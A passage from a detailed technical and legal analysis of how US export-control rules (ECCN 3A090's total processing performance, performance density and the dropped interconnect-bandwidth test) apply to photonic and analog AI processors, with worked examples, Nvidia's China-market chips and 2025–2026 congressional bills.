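| PACE | 64 × 64 array at 1 GHz | 7.61 |
| Lithium niobate chip | Single products | 8.22 |
| The same | 256 × 256 matrices, in blocks | 9.87 |

Speed reduces precision. The system Zhou and colleagues tested lost about three bits between its slowest and fastest tests, although they say earlier systems running above 10 billion samples a second had only 3 to 5 bits. They attribute the remaining error at 128 billion samples a second to a correction that covered only part of the signal's frequency range.

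The lithium niobate results show that sums can be more precise than the products in them, probably because random errors partly cancel. Over 60 cycles of a repeated operation, the sums averaged 9.84 bits while single products stayed at 8.58. The chip's 256 channels were fairly uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.144 bits.

Gong and colleagues' measurements show that input length and precision are separate quantities. When they multiplied random pairs of numbers, the average error was 0.61 for 3-bit numbers, whose largest possible product is 49, and 172 for 7-bit numbers, whose largest possible product is 16,129. In both cases the error was slightly more than 1% of the maximum. Using the longer inputs barely changed the relative error, but it would more than double the TPP under the 2023 definition.

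### Several passes through a 4-bit array

A chip with short inputs can still multiply long numbers, in the same way that people multiply on paper one digit at a time. A 4-bit digit runs from 0 to 15, so an 8-bit number has two of them. For instance, 180 is 11 × 16 + 4, and 53 is 3 × 16 + 5. To multiply 180 by 53, the array computes four small products:

- 11 × 3 = 33, which counts 256 times
- 11 × 5 = 55, which counts 16 times
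- 4 × 3 = 12, which counts 16 times
- 4 × 5 = 20, which counts once.

Digital logic then adds 8,448 + 880 + 192 + 20 to get 9,540, the correct answer.

Suppose the array performs 600 trillion 4-bit MACs a second. Each full MAC takes two passes if only the inputs are 8-bit, and four if the weights are 8-bit as well.

| Inputs | Weights | Passes | MacTOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
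| 4-bit | 4-bit | 1 | 600 | 4 | 4,800 |
| 8-bit | 4-bit | 2 | 300 | 8 | 4,800 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 4 | 150 | 8 | 2,400 |

The number of passes grows with the bit lengths of both numbers, but BIS counts only the longer length. Extra passes therefore either lower TPP or leave it unchanged. Since the exporter must use the highest value, this chip has a TPP of 4,800 no matter how its owner runs it.

A designer could still lower the score by building hardware that combines the partial products itself. The LightMat-HP design computes all four products of 5-bit pieces at once, using four modulators and two colours of light. Counted as four 5-bit multipliers, this unit contributes twice as much TPP as when counted as one 10-bit multiplier. If the chip always combines the four products, its user can only perform 10-bit multiplications, so the lower score is reasonable.

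Slicing lets a chip handle longer numbers without necessarily making the results more precise. Suppose each optical product has an error of 1% of its maximum of 225, or 2.25. When the chip multiplies the leading product by 256, the error grows to 576. That is still 0.9% of the largest product of two 8-bit numbers, so the four passes have added almost no precision. They give their full benefit only if the chip can round each partial result to the exact whole number. For one pair of 4-bit digits, it has to distinguish 226 possible values, which takes 8 bits at the output, and a sum of many products takes more bits.

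Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware*, object to slicing partly for this reason. The output converter has to capture every partial result in full, which limits the size of the array, and the extra multiplications may slow the device. Gong and colleagues got useful results, with an average error below 0.75% for sums of 32 to 1,024 products, but a true 10-bit multiplication would be considerably more accurate.

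### Shared exponents

Basumallik and colleagues at Lightmatter prefer the shared scale factors that the company later used in its photonic processor. Each row of weights and each list of inputs gets its own scale. Dividing each block by its largest number makes full use of the available levels, even if the original numbers were tiny.

The output is the bottleneck here too. With 8-bit inputs, 8-bit weights and 128 products in a sum, an exact result needs about 8 + 8 + 7 − 1 = 22 bits. Amplification helps because each doubling of the signal captures one more low-order bit and loses one high-order bit, which neural networks rarely use. In tests that included a model of the hardware's noise, six standard data-centre networks lost less than 1% of their quality with sums of eight products and no amplification. With 128 products and suitable amplification, four of the six stayed within that limit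 without retraining.

This method needs no extra passes, so it does not reduce MacTOPS. But it makes the bit length disputable, because Lightmatter describes its operations as "16-bit". There is a reasonable argument for taking that literally, since in Basumallik and colleagues' scheme the inputs and weights start as 16-bit floating-point numbers and the results return to that format. BIS also counts the whole length of a digital floating-point number, including the exponent, although the exponent does not go through the multiplier.

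The argument for 8 bits is stronger for the scheme in the 2022 paper. The chip rounds each number to 8 bits before multiplying, so the discarded bits cannot affect the product. A digital chip that did the same with 16-bit numbers would have 8-bit inputs to its multiplication. The scale adds only an eighth of a bit per number, since 128 numbers share one 16-bit value. Still, a company that advertises 16-bit operations gives BIS a reason to use 16, although the presumption in favour of the manufacturer's highest claim covers only the rate of MACs.

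### Remainders and repeated correction

*Mirage* (2023) proposes a photonic processor for training that replaces each long number with several short remainders. To multiply 58 by 53, such a machine could use the remainders after division by 13, 15 and 16. For 58 these are 6, 13 and 10, and for 53 they are 1, 8 and 5. Multiplying each pair and taking the remainder again gives 6, 14 and 2. The only number below 3,120 (13 × 15 × 16) with those three remainders is 3,074, which is 58 × 53.

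Every remainder here, including the results, fits into 4 bits, so this method avoids the long outputs that slicing requires. Light suits this method because delaying a wave by a whole wavelength leaves it unchanged, so its phase retains only a remainder. But small errors can have large effects. If noise changes the last remainder from 2 to 3, the answer becomes 2,099 instead of 3,074.

The machine in this example replaces one 6-bit multiplication with three 4-bit ones. For TPP, counting the short multiplications gives 3 × 4 = 12 and counting the long one gives 6, so the score again depends on whether the user can access the short multiplications separately.

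Zhou and colleagues correct the results instead. They calculated how electric charge spreads along a wire by solving a set of equations with a 100 × 100 matrix. The optics found a rough solution with about 6 bits of precision, a digital computer calculated how far off it was, and the optics then computed a correction. After two rounds, the solution was within 0.25% of the reference, and the optics had performed 11 of the 14 matrix products. Correcting the results doesn't change TPP, because the inputs to each multiplication have the same bit length as before.

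### The fixed factor of 8 in the 2022 rule

In the 2022 version of 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security had exporters of analog chips multiply the number of operations by 8, regardless of the converters, the noise or the software format. The same factor applied to chips that store or process several levels per signal.

The main advantage of the factor was certainty, because a company could calculate the score before building the chip, without measuring noise, choosing among formulas or deciding how bright the laser should be. It also kept analog designs from being scored under the digital rule, which in 2022 used the bit length of the longest input or output. Under that rule, a sum with a 22-bit result could have counted as 22 bits.

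Eight bits was also a plausible choice, since Gong and colleagues give 4 to 8 bits as the typical range for photonic accelerators, though it is at the top of that range. The comparison below assumes 600 trillion operations a second under both rules and ignores their different ways of counting operations.

| Analog device | 2022 score | 2023 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit inputs and weights | 4,800 | 2,400 |
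| 8-bit inputs and weights | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 16-bit software format, if it counts as 16 bits | 4,800 | 9,600 |

The fixed factor made the scores of 4-bit devices twice as high as they should have been. A digital chip with the same speed and inputs could have scored half as much, although Meyer and colleagues note that neural networks often tolerate about four bits on either kind of hardware. Reducing precision, one of the main ways to save power in optics, also did not lower a device's score. A device that offered 16-bit numbers at full speed scored no more than an 8-bit one, which was too low if its results were accurate to 16 bits but reasonable if the format only rescaled 8-bit numbers.

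For chips with digital inputs, the 2023 definition is fairer than the fixed factor and nearly as certain, provided BIS accepts the length of the user's numbers as the bit length. The fixed factor was more useful for chips whose inputs are analog from the start, because the current notes provide no way to score them.

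## Scoring real photonic processors, with performance density

An exporter who has a count of MACs and a bit length can calculate a TPP with one multiplication. Even if the optics count in full, the best-documented photonic processors score below 1,600, the lowest TPP threshold in 3A090. The exception is the machine from Opticore, the Berkeley start-up, but its score depends on a speed that the company describes only as potential.

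Above a total processing performance of 1,600, a chip's classification often depends on its performance density. This produces some odd results for photonic packages, because most of their area is not counted in the density calculation.

### The scores of five processors

The low and high scores below use the shortest and longest bit lengths that a manufacturer or BIS might propose for each machine. The last column gives the high score as a share of each of the 1,600, 2,400 and 4,800 thresholds.

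| Processor | Trillion operations per second | Low TPP | High TPP | Share of 1,600 / 2,400 / 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightIN | 1.92 | 12 (6.22 bits) | 15 (8 bits) | 1% / 0.6% / 0.3% |
| PACE | 8.2 | 62 (7.61 bits) | 66 (8 bits) | 4% / 3% / 1% |
| PACE 2, optical part | 32.8 | 131 (4 bits) | 262 (8 bits) | 16% / 11% / 5% |
| Lightmatter | 65.5 | 524 (8 bits) | 1,048 (16 bits) | 66% / 44% / 22% |
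| Opticore (company's claim) | 1,000 | 7,000 (7 bits) | 8,000 (8 bits) | 500% / 333% / 167% |

At 4.1 MacTOPS and 8 bits, PACE scores 2 × 4.1 × 8, or about 66. It would take 74 such chips to reach 4,800. The low scores for PACE and for the small programmable mesh in *LightIN* use measured accuracy as the bit length, which BIS's definition probably rules out, but the difference is too small to matter. PACE 2 also has an electronic matrix unit on its card. If that unit worked at 8 bits and shared a package with the optics, the total would be about 520.

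Lightmatter's score is the least certain of the first four. The company reports a speed of 65.5 trillion "16-bit" operations a second, which gives a score of 1,048 if BIS accepts the label, or 524 if it uses the 8-bit precision inside the optics. Lightmatter may also have counted each MAC as one operation instead of the conventional two. The four cores hold 65,536 weights, so they would reach the reported speed under that count if they ran at 1 GHz. Both scores would then double, and the higher one, 2,097, would be above 1,600. The scores in the table are more likely because they follow the convention.

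A larger version could cross the thresholds at the present speed. According to Physics World, members of the team say the architecture could scale to 512 × 512 units on a single die, 16 times the size of a present core. One such die would score about 2,100 at 8 bits and 4,200 at 16 bits, and a package of four would exceed 4,800 at either bit length.

Opticore claims 1,000 trillion operations a second by assuming that all the system's detectors work at once, but the system has only 64 modulator channels. If half of them carried inputs and half carried weights, they could supply data for 32 × 32 = 1,024 different products at a time. At 20 billion samples a second, that gives 41 trillion operations a second and a TPP of about 330 at 8 bits. At the claimed speed, the TPP would fall below 4,800 only if the inputs and weights were both 4 bits or shorter.

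Some published figures cannot be converted into a TPP. For example, Live in the Future's *A Lab Trained a Billion-Parameter AI Model Using 30 Watts* reports that a server from the Oxford spin-out Lumai runs the language model Llama 70B in real time, and that another optical machine achieves 50 trillion operations a second per watt. The Lumai result covers one task, and the other figure measures efficiency, which gives a speed only if the hardware's power draw is known.

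### Why BIS added performance density

Performance density closes a loophole in the TPP threshold. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis points out that a designer could easily build an AI supercomputer from chips that each stay below the threshold but together exceed it. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* quotes an official who said the aim was to stop "chiplet workarounds that take certain chips and string them together".

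The test works because splitting a chip does not change its density. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 6,000 on 750 square millimetres of advanced silicon, a density of 8. Its manufacturer divides the design into three chips, each with a TPP of 2,000 on 250 square millimetres. Each chip's TPP is below 4,800, but its density is still 8, so 3A090.a covers all three.

With four chips instead of three, each would score 1,500 and escape the controls, since density does not matter below a TPP of 1,600. Lightmatter's processor also falls below that threshold. The company's servers hold up to eight of these processors, with a combined TPP of 8,384 at 16 bits, but BIS looks at the performance of a single chip. A buyer would need five processors, drawing about 400 watts in total, to exceed a combined TPP of 4,800.

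### Which dies count towards the area

Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the 'applicable die area', the divisor in performance density. The most common non-planar type is the FinFET, in which current flows through a raised, fin-shaped channel. TSMC switched from planar transistors to FinFETs in 2014, with its 16-nanometre process, according to its *Transistor Structure*. PACE's 28-nanometre control chip is therefore planar, and the 12-nanometre control dies in Lightmatter's package are almost certainly non-planar.

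Manufacturers normally make photonic dies on older, planar processes because optical components are far too large to benefit from the smallest transistors. A die that contains only waveguides and analog circuits is also hard to describe as a logic die.

BIS answered several questions about area in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023):

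- The whole of a logic die counts, including any memory on it.
- If a package combines several small dies, the exporter leaves out those with planar transistors.
- If logic dies sit on top of each other, the area of every level counts.
- High-bandwidth memory does not count, because it is memory and not logic.

To calculate performance density for a stack like Lightmatter's, an exporter must count the area of the control dies but leave out the photonic cores above or below them. Physics World gives the size of each core as 14 × 24.96 millimetres, or 349 square millimetres, so the four cores excluded total about 1,400 square millimetres.

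Optical processors need a lot of memory, so designers have some control over performance density through where they put it. Memory on the control die adds to the area and lowers the density. The same memory on a separate die would presumably not count toward the area, by analogy with high-bandwidth memory, so the density would be higher.

A die that combined waveguides and non-planar logic would be a new case. BIS wrote in 2023 that it knew of no single logic die with more than one transistor architecture. If BIS treated waveguides as it treats on-chip memory, the whole die would count toward the area, and the bulky optics would lower the performance density considerably.

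### A package with a TPP of 2,000

None of the first four processors in the table reaches a TPP of 1,600, so the following example uses a hypothetical package for data centres with a TPP of 2,000. Only the area of its non-planar control electronics varies.

| Non-planar logic area | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 150 mm² | 13.3 | 3A090.a |
| 400 mm² | 5.0 | 3A090.b |
| 700 mm² | 2.9 | Outside both paragraphs |
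| None | 2,000 divided by zero | Unclear |

At this TPP, the package falls under 3A090.a if it has up to 337 square millimetres of non-planar logic, under 3A090.b if it has more than 337 and up to 625, and under neither if it has more than 625.

Leaving out the photonic area greatly increases the performance density. Suppose the package with the 150 mm² control die also contains four photonic dies as big as Lightmatter's. If all the silicon counted, the total area would be about 1,550 mm² and the density 1.3, too low for either paragraph. Under the actual definition, the density is ten times higher, which puts the package in the stricter tier. The excluded dies do most of the arithmetic, so the result is a poor measure of how much computing the manufacturer gets from a given area.

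Using older electronics can make the classification stricter. If the designer of the 400 mm² version moved half of its control logic to a planar die, only the remaining 200 mm² would count toward the die area. The performance density would rise from 5.0 to 10, and the package would move from 3A090.b to 3A090.a, even though it was no faster and probably used more power. If the designer moved the other half as well, the counted area would be zero and the performance density would be undefined.

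### Packages with no non-planar logic

Neither the technical notes to 3A090 nor BIS's 2023 answers on die area cover a divisor of zero. This case hardly arises for electronic chips, because manufacturers of fast processors moved to non-planar transistors years ago. It could realistically arise for photonic processors, because the optics can do the fast computing while a planar 28-nanometre chip controls them.

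On one reading, such a package has no performance density, so it cannot have one "of 5.92 or more". Only the TPP threshold of 4,800 in 3A090.a.1 could then apply to it, and the imaginary package would be outside 3A090.

The other reading treats the density as infinite, because density grows without limit as the non-planar area shrinks. A package with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 200 if its non-planar area is 10 square millimetres, and 2,000 if it is 1 square millimetre. It would be strange if removing the last square millimetre freed the package from control. On this reading, 3A090.a covers every data-centre package with a TPP of at least 1,600 and no non-planar logic.

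The first reading fits the text better, since a product has to meet the stated parameters and an undefined number does not meet them. The purpose of the test supports the second. BIS probably excluded planar dies so that nobody could lower a product's density by adding cheap old silicon, and nothing suggests it meant to exempt products made entirely from such silicon. A buyer could combine such products as easily as any others. Still, an exporter can only apply the definition as written, and it does not produce a number for these products.

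At 1 GHz and 8 bits, a single array enters the gap at 317 × 317 and leaves it at 548 × 548, where the TPP reaches 4,800. A 512 × 512 array, which the Lightmatter team considers possible on one die, would score about 4,190 at that speed. With control electronics like PACE's, it would be outside 3A090 on one reading and in its strictest tier on the other. The Bureau of Industry and Security offered in its 2023 answers to respond to concrete examples, and a company with such a product should ask before it ships anything.

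### Chips that are not for data centres

The exclusion for chips with a TPP below 4,800 applies only if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed the chip for data centres. A chip designed for cameras loses the exclusion if the manufacturer also recommends it for servers in a brochure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added the exclusion along with performance density to keep the lower thresholds from covering more and more ordinary products as those products got faster. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials had in mind the chips in games hardware, phones, laptops and electric vehicles. The wording is not limited to consumer goods, so a photonic chip for inspecting parts in a factory could also qualify.

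Lightmatter's processor clearly could not, since the company presents it in a rack of servers. A vision chip like ACCEL would be a good candidate. PACE 2 is harder to classify because a plug-in card can go into a server or a workstation, so much would depend on how Lightelligence advertises it. BIS asks for this kind of evidence in at least one related procedure. In *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, it tells exporters to submit a data sheet or other document that shows whether a product is for data centres or consumers.

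If the manufacturer designs and sells the package with a TPP of 2,000 only for driver-assistance cameras, the exclusion removes it from 3A090.a and .b, regardless of the area of its non-planar logic. The exclusion also removes it from 3A001.z, though it could still fall under the lower-tier entry 3A991.p.

The exclusion ends at a TPP of 4,800, but a licence exception may be available. Under the February 2025 text of 3A090, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) each cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are not for data centres, as well as data-centre chips in 3A090.b. For exports to China, the exporter has to use NAC, notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days to learn whether the agency requires a licence. ACA covers many other destinations and needs no notification, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) explained when it separated the two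 exceptions.

The hypothetical data-centre package could therefore go to China under NAC if it had a 400 mm² control die and BIS did not object. With a 150 mm² die, it would need a licence. A NAC notification has to state the product's performance density, so a company with a photonic chip for cameras that has a TPP above 4,800 and only planar electronics would have no figure to give.

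## The 2022 interconnect-bandwidth test and its removal in 2023

TPP and performance density describe how fast a chip calculates. The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at or above a minimum rate, so a chip's links, whether copper or optical, could decide whether it needed a licence. BIS dropped this condition a year later. Interconnect bandwidth has since returned as a criterion in a licence requirement for one Nvidia chip and in several bills in Congress.

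### Two conditions at once

Paragraph 3A090.a covered only chips that had, or could be programmed to have, an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 gigabytes a second or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted transfers over all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to and from volatile memories. Without this exception, almost all AI chips would have met the condition, because they typically read their own memory at well over 600 gigabytes a second.

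Suppliers of optical links usually work in bits instead of bytes, and give the speed in one direction. A byte has 8 bits, so 600 gigabytes a second is 4,800 gigabits, or 4.8 terabits, with both directions added. A chip that sends and receives equally fast reached the limit at 2.4 terabits a second each way. A port sold as "400 gigabit" carries that much in each direction and counts as 0.8 terabits, so six such ports came to exactly 4.8. (It is a coincidence that 4,800 is also the processing threshold.)

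The entry covered a chip only if it met the transfer-rate threshold and had a processing score of at least 4,800. A chip with a score of 50,000 and links of 599 gigabytes a second was therefore outside the entry, as was a chip with a score of 4,799 and links ten times as fast.

Because the rule covered chips "programmable to have" the threshold transfer rate, a manufacturer could not avoid it by slowing the links with a software setting that a customer could change back. As with processing speed, BIS assumed that the rate was the highest one the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

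### What the test meant for optical hardware

BIS counted bytes whether they travelled over copper or as light. If a fibre carried sixteen wavelengths, each with its own data, all sixteen counted. Light from an external laser did not count, because it carries no data until a modulator acts on it. The light that a vision chip receives from a scene did not count either, because it does not come from an integrated circuit.

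The table shows how the two conditions worked together for four hypothetical chips. It is based on a 16-lane PCI Express 5.0 server bus, which carries about 64 gigabytes a second each way.

| Hypothetical chip | Transfer rate (gigabytes a second) | Processing score | 2022 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic processor on a server bus | 128 | 6,400 | Outside |
| The same processor with six 400-gigabit optical ports | 728 | 6,400 | Inside |
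| A slower photonic processor with the same ports | 728 | 3,200 | Outside |
| Optical interconnect chip | 2,000 | 0 | Outside |

The 2022 test did not restrict a chip that connected to others over a slow server bus, however fast the chip multiplied. This had some justification, because chips that train a large model together over such a bus spend much of their time waiting for data. But a single chip on a slow bus can still be very useful for running a smaller model that fits in its own memory.

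An optical multiplier, however, needs a lot of data. Under the 2022 way of counting, a 388 × 388 array at 1 GHz reached a score of 4,800. If each number takes one byte, the array takes in 388 gigabytes a second and sends out the same amount, for a total of 776. If memory and control logic sat in the same package, this data stayed inside the integrated circuit and the rate at its edge could be low. If a separately packaged chip supplied the data, the processor met the first condition. A larger, slower array would have avoided the condition even with a separately packaged chip. A 548 × 548 array at 0.5 GHz had about the same score and needed only 548 gigabytes a second in total.

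It is unclear how the test applied to an optical core that received analog voltages from converters on another chip, because BIS gave no way to convert voltages to bytes. If BIS had used the same 8 bits per value that it used for analog processing, each voltage would have counted as one byte and the 388 × 388 core would again have been at 776. The manufacturer could have argued that the core had no transfer rate.

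A similar problem arises when optics connect a processor to a shared pool of memory elsewhere in the rack. The memory chips are volatile, but the processor exchanges data with an optical transceiver or a memory controller, neither of which is a memory. Read literally, the exception did not cover such a link, although it would have covered the same data arriving from DRAM next to the processor.

### Why a pure interconnect stayed outside

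An optical interconnect could carry many times 600 gigabytes a second and still not meet the second condition. Two arguments against this were conceivable in 2022, both based on BIS's broad definition of an operation.

A modulator in an optical transmitter has an input and an output, which was arguably enough to make it one of BIS's photonic computational units. The 2N−1 formula gives it one operation per update, so at 100 billion symbols a second it would perform 0.1 trillion operations a second and score 0.8. This reading is far-fetched, since a modulator in a link computes nothing. It also makes no practical difference, because an interconnect would need 6,000 such modulators on one chip to reach 4,800.

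The second argument concerned the digital logic in and around the links. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations", and a commenter pointed out that this could include any data processing, such as the work of a router or switch. BIS answered in 2023 that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment or to parts designed for it. In the 2023 entry only multiply-accumulates count, so moving and encoding bits no longer adds to the score.

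### The A800 and H800

Nvidia was the first company to design chips around the bandwidth limit. Its A100, the standard data-centre chip of the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and has links to other GPUs that carry 600 gigabytes a second. That score and link speed are so close to the limits that BIS probably set the limits with this chip in mind. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which has the same processing speed but links of only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a version of the more powerful H100 with slower links.

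The table uses Nvidia's published speeds and includes the later H20. The link speeds leave out the server bus, which also counted towards the 600 GB/s limit, but including it does not change which of these chips reach the limit.

| Chip | Links to other GPUs (gigabytes a second) | Processing score | 2022 entry | 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Inside | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Outside | 3A090.a |
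| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Inside | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 900 | About 2,370 | Outside | Outside |

The H800 shows the weakness of requiring both conditions. Its score was more than three times the processing threshold, yet a Chinese company could buy it without a licence under 3A090. A designer only has to keep a chip below one of the two thresholds, and will naturally choose whichever limit hurts customers least. Nvidia slowed the links between chips. Programmers can hide part of the resulting delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit, but they cannot make up for lower processing speed this way.

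A maker of photonic processors could have made the same choice even more easily, because optical ports are separate components that can be left off a package. It could have sold a version with six ports in the United States and one with fewer in China. With an older server bus, which carries 64 gigabytes a second counting both directions, five ports would have brought the total to 564, below the threshold of 600. With the faster bus in the first table, five ports would have exceeded the threshold, so the company would have had to leave off two ports instead of one.

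### Why BIS dropped the bandwidth condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022), revised after the 2023 rule came out, attributes the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. The bureau's press release (2023) gives the same explanation. Neither document mentions Nvidia or specifies the technological developments.

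BIS was more specific about the problem in the preamble to the 2023 rule, where it said it had learned that certain chips the 2022 rule did not cover "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links this directly to Nvidia's products for China and notes that BIS removed the parameter the company had designed them around. Those products are very likely the main reason for the removal. Without the bandwidth condition, the A800 and H800 needed a licence because of their processing scores alone, so BIS did not have to change the threshold of 4,800.

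Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes the removal of bandwidth and the addition of performance density as a joint response to workarounds in which a buyer combines many smaller chips. Under the bandwidth condition, BIS left a powerful chip uncontrolled if it was hard to combine with others. It uses performance density to control weaker chips, on the assumption that buyers will find a way to connect many of them. Better interconnects, including optical ones, make that assumption more reasonable, since a buyer can obtain links separately from the processors. But a link outside the package cannot carry more data than the processor's own inputs and outputs allow, so better cables did not remove the A800's limit.

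### "BIS retains this parameter"

One passage in the 2023 preamble contradicts this. A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" and referred the commenter to the new technical notes for clarity. The parameter does not appear in the revised entry or its notes.

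The control list entry governs, because a preamble cannot add a condition that the list does not contain. The rest of the rule is also consistent with removing the bandwidth test, because BIS deleted all of the old paragraph a, including its opening words. BIS's public information page makes clear that the agency intended to remove the test.

The sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft in which BIS kept the condition and explained it better. BIS may instead have been thinking of 3A991.p, the lower-tier entry, which still includes the parameter. Either way, a company that relied on the preamble to export a chip with slow links and a TPP of 4,800 would be making a serious mistake.

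### The 150-gigabyte test in 3A991.p

Under 3A991.p.2, a chip falls into the lower tier if its aggregate bidirectional transfer rate is 150 gigabytes a second or more, again not counting transfers to or from volatile memories. That is 1.2 terabits a second with both directions added, or 600 gigabits a second each way. BIS wrote this test in 2022 and kept it in 2023.

Unlike the old 3A090 test, the lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, covers a chip that meets either the speed threshold of 8 trillion operations a second or the transfer-rate threshold, so a chip that does no arithmetic can qualify by its links alone. Two 400-gigabit ports are enough, because they add up to 200 gigabytes a second. An optical interconnect chip that never came close to meeting the 3A090 test can therefore fall under 3A991.p, provided that no other entry describes it.

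The consequences are mild, since a sale to China normally needs no licence under this tier. The limit is also low by current standards. A 16-lane PCI Express 5.0 bus carries 128 gigabytes a second, just below the limit, and the next generation carries about 256. A chip can therefore now meet the test with only an ordinary server connection.

BIS never published the definition the commenter had asked for, so it is still unclear how to calculate the rate. For an optical chip, the main uncertainty is whether to count only the data a user sends or everything on the fibre. Optical links add bits that let the receiver correct errors, which typically raises the total by a few per cent. A chip that carries 145 gigabytes of user data a second could exceed 150 if those bits count. The rate that applies would probably be the highest one the manufacturer claims, which for most products is the rounded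 speed on the datasheet.

### The net effect on photonic processors

Two changes to 3A090 in 2023 affected photonic processors. The removal of the bandwidth condition made it easier for a chip to fall under 3A090, but the removal of the paragraph that expressly covered analog hardware made it harder for an analog chip to do so.

A processor with a score of 6,400, nearly all of it from the optics, would clearly have needed a licence for China in 2022 if it had fast optical ports, and clearly would not have needed one if it used an ordinary server bus. Since 2023, link speed has made no difference, and the need for a licence has depended on whether the optics count towards TPP. If they do, BIS extended the control to photonic processors with slow links. If they do not, it removed the control from those with fast links.

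The released group would be the more worrying one, because a buyer could combine photonic processors that have fast optical ports into a large training system. BIS gave no sign of having considered this. Electronic chips had made the bandwidth condition a problem, and removing the condition solved it.

When the bandwidth test was removed, manufacturers mainly lost certainty. In 2022, a company with a product on a server bus could add up the bandwidth of its links, find that the total was much less than 600 gigabytes a second, and stop there, without deciding what counted as an operation or a bit length in an optical multiplier. Now it can avoid those questions only if the product's highest arguable TPP is below 1,600. Most of the processors that companies have described so far are below that threshold, so the change has had little practical effect on them.

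### The H20 requirement of April 2025

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China by making the opposite tradeoff. It cut the processing speed until TPP and performance density were below the new limits, and kept the links at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100's. The chip also reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second. It would have easily met the 2022 bandwidth condition but not the processing condition, so neither version of 3A090 covered it.

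The US government closed this gap without changing the entry. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that officials had told it on 9 April 2025 of a new licence requirement for exports to China and other arms-embargoed destinations. The requirement covered the H20 and any other circuits that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one.

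The filing gives no numbers, and its wording leaves the scope unclear. If interconnect bandwidth alone was enough, a licence requirement applied to any circuit with links of 900 gigabytes (7.2 terabits) a second. Nine 400-gigabit optical ports reach that speed. The chips in network switches also reach it, including those in the switches with co-packaged optics that Nvidia has developed, but switch chips do not train models.

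A narrower reading, that the requirement covered only AI processors, is more plausible. RTHK's *Nvidia set back by new US ban on H20 chip* (2025) describes it as applying to Nvidia GPUs with bandwidth similar to the H20's, and Fortune (2025) reported in April that it also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. Since the government imposed the requirement by notifying companies directly, a photonics company that received no notice presumably had no new obligation. The requirement did show, however, that fast links could attract regulators' attention even when a chip's TPP was low.

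Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, but in its quarterly results Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase obligations it could no longer use. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration reversed course in July and signalled that it might allow H20 sales to China as part of a trade truce.

In January 2026, BIS set out a case-by-case review for some sales to China, with limits on TPP and memory bandwidth but not on interconnect bandwidth. Fast optical links to other processors therefore do not disqualify an otherwise eligible photonic processor from this review.

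### Bandwidth thresholds in bills of 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress have tried to write both kinds of bandwidth into law. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues from both parties, would require exporters of advanced chips to certify that American customers had the first chance to buy them. It defines such chips partly by their classification under 3A090 and partly by its own list of thresholds. A data-centre chip with one or more digital processing units would qualify if it had any of the following:

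- a TPP, or a combination of TPP and performance density, above limits close to those in 3A090
- DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes a second or more
- a total of 1,700 gigabytes a second or more for DRAM and interconnect together.

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* presents the bill as a response to President Trump's decision to allow H20 exports. The bill would cover the H20 because of its memory bandwidth. The chip's interconnect bandwidth alone would not be enough, since 900 GB/s is below the 1,100 GB/s threshold.

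According to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the bill's text was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in September 2025, while the White House adviser David Sacks urged senators to remove it. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published a version with the same kind of definition in October. The Senate passed the measure, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the administration adopted the measure's core principles in the January 2026 rule.

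The AI OVERWATCH Act has the same bandwidth thresholds but aims to give Congress a say in each licence. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in the House in December 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it the following month, according to 3DTested's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) followed on 30 April 2026 and went to the Banking Committee. In June, Mast offered the text again as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), so it had not become law by then.

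Under this bill, BIS would have to send Congress the details of a proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. For a stricter category of "restricted" chips, BIS would have to refuse every licence for China and other countries of concern. The definition of that category doesn't include bandwidth, so BIS could still license a chip covered only because of its interconnect bandwidth, but only once two weeks had passed since the administration sent Congress a required strategy on AI competition with China.

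| Test | Link threshold (gigabytes a second) | In terabits a second | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090, 2022 | 600 | 4.8 | No, the chip also needed a score of 4,800 |
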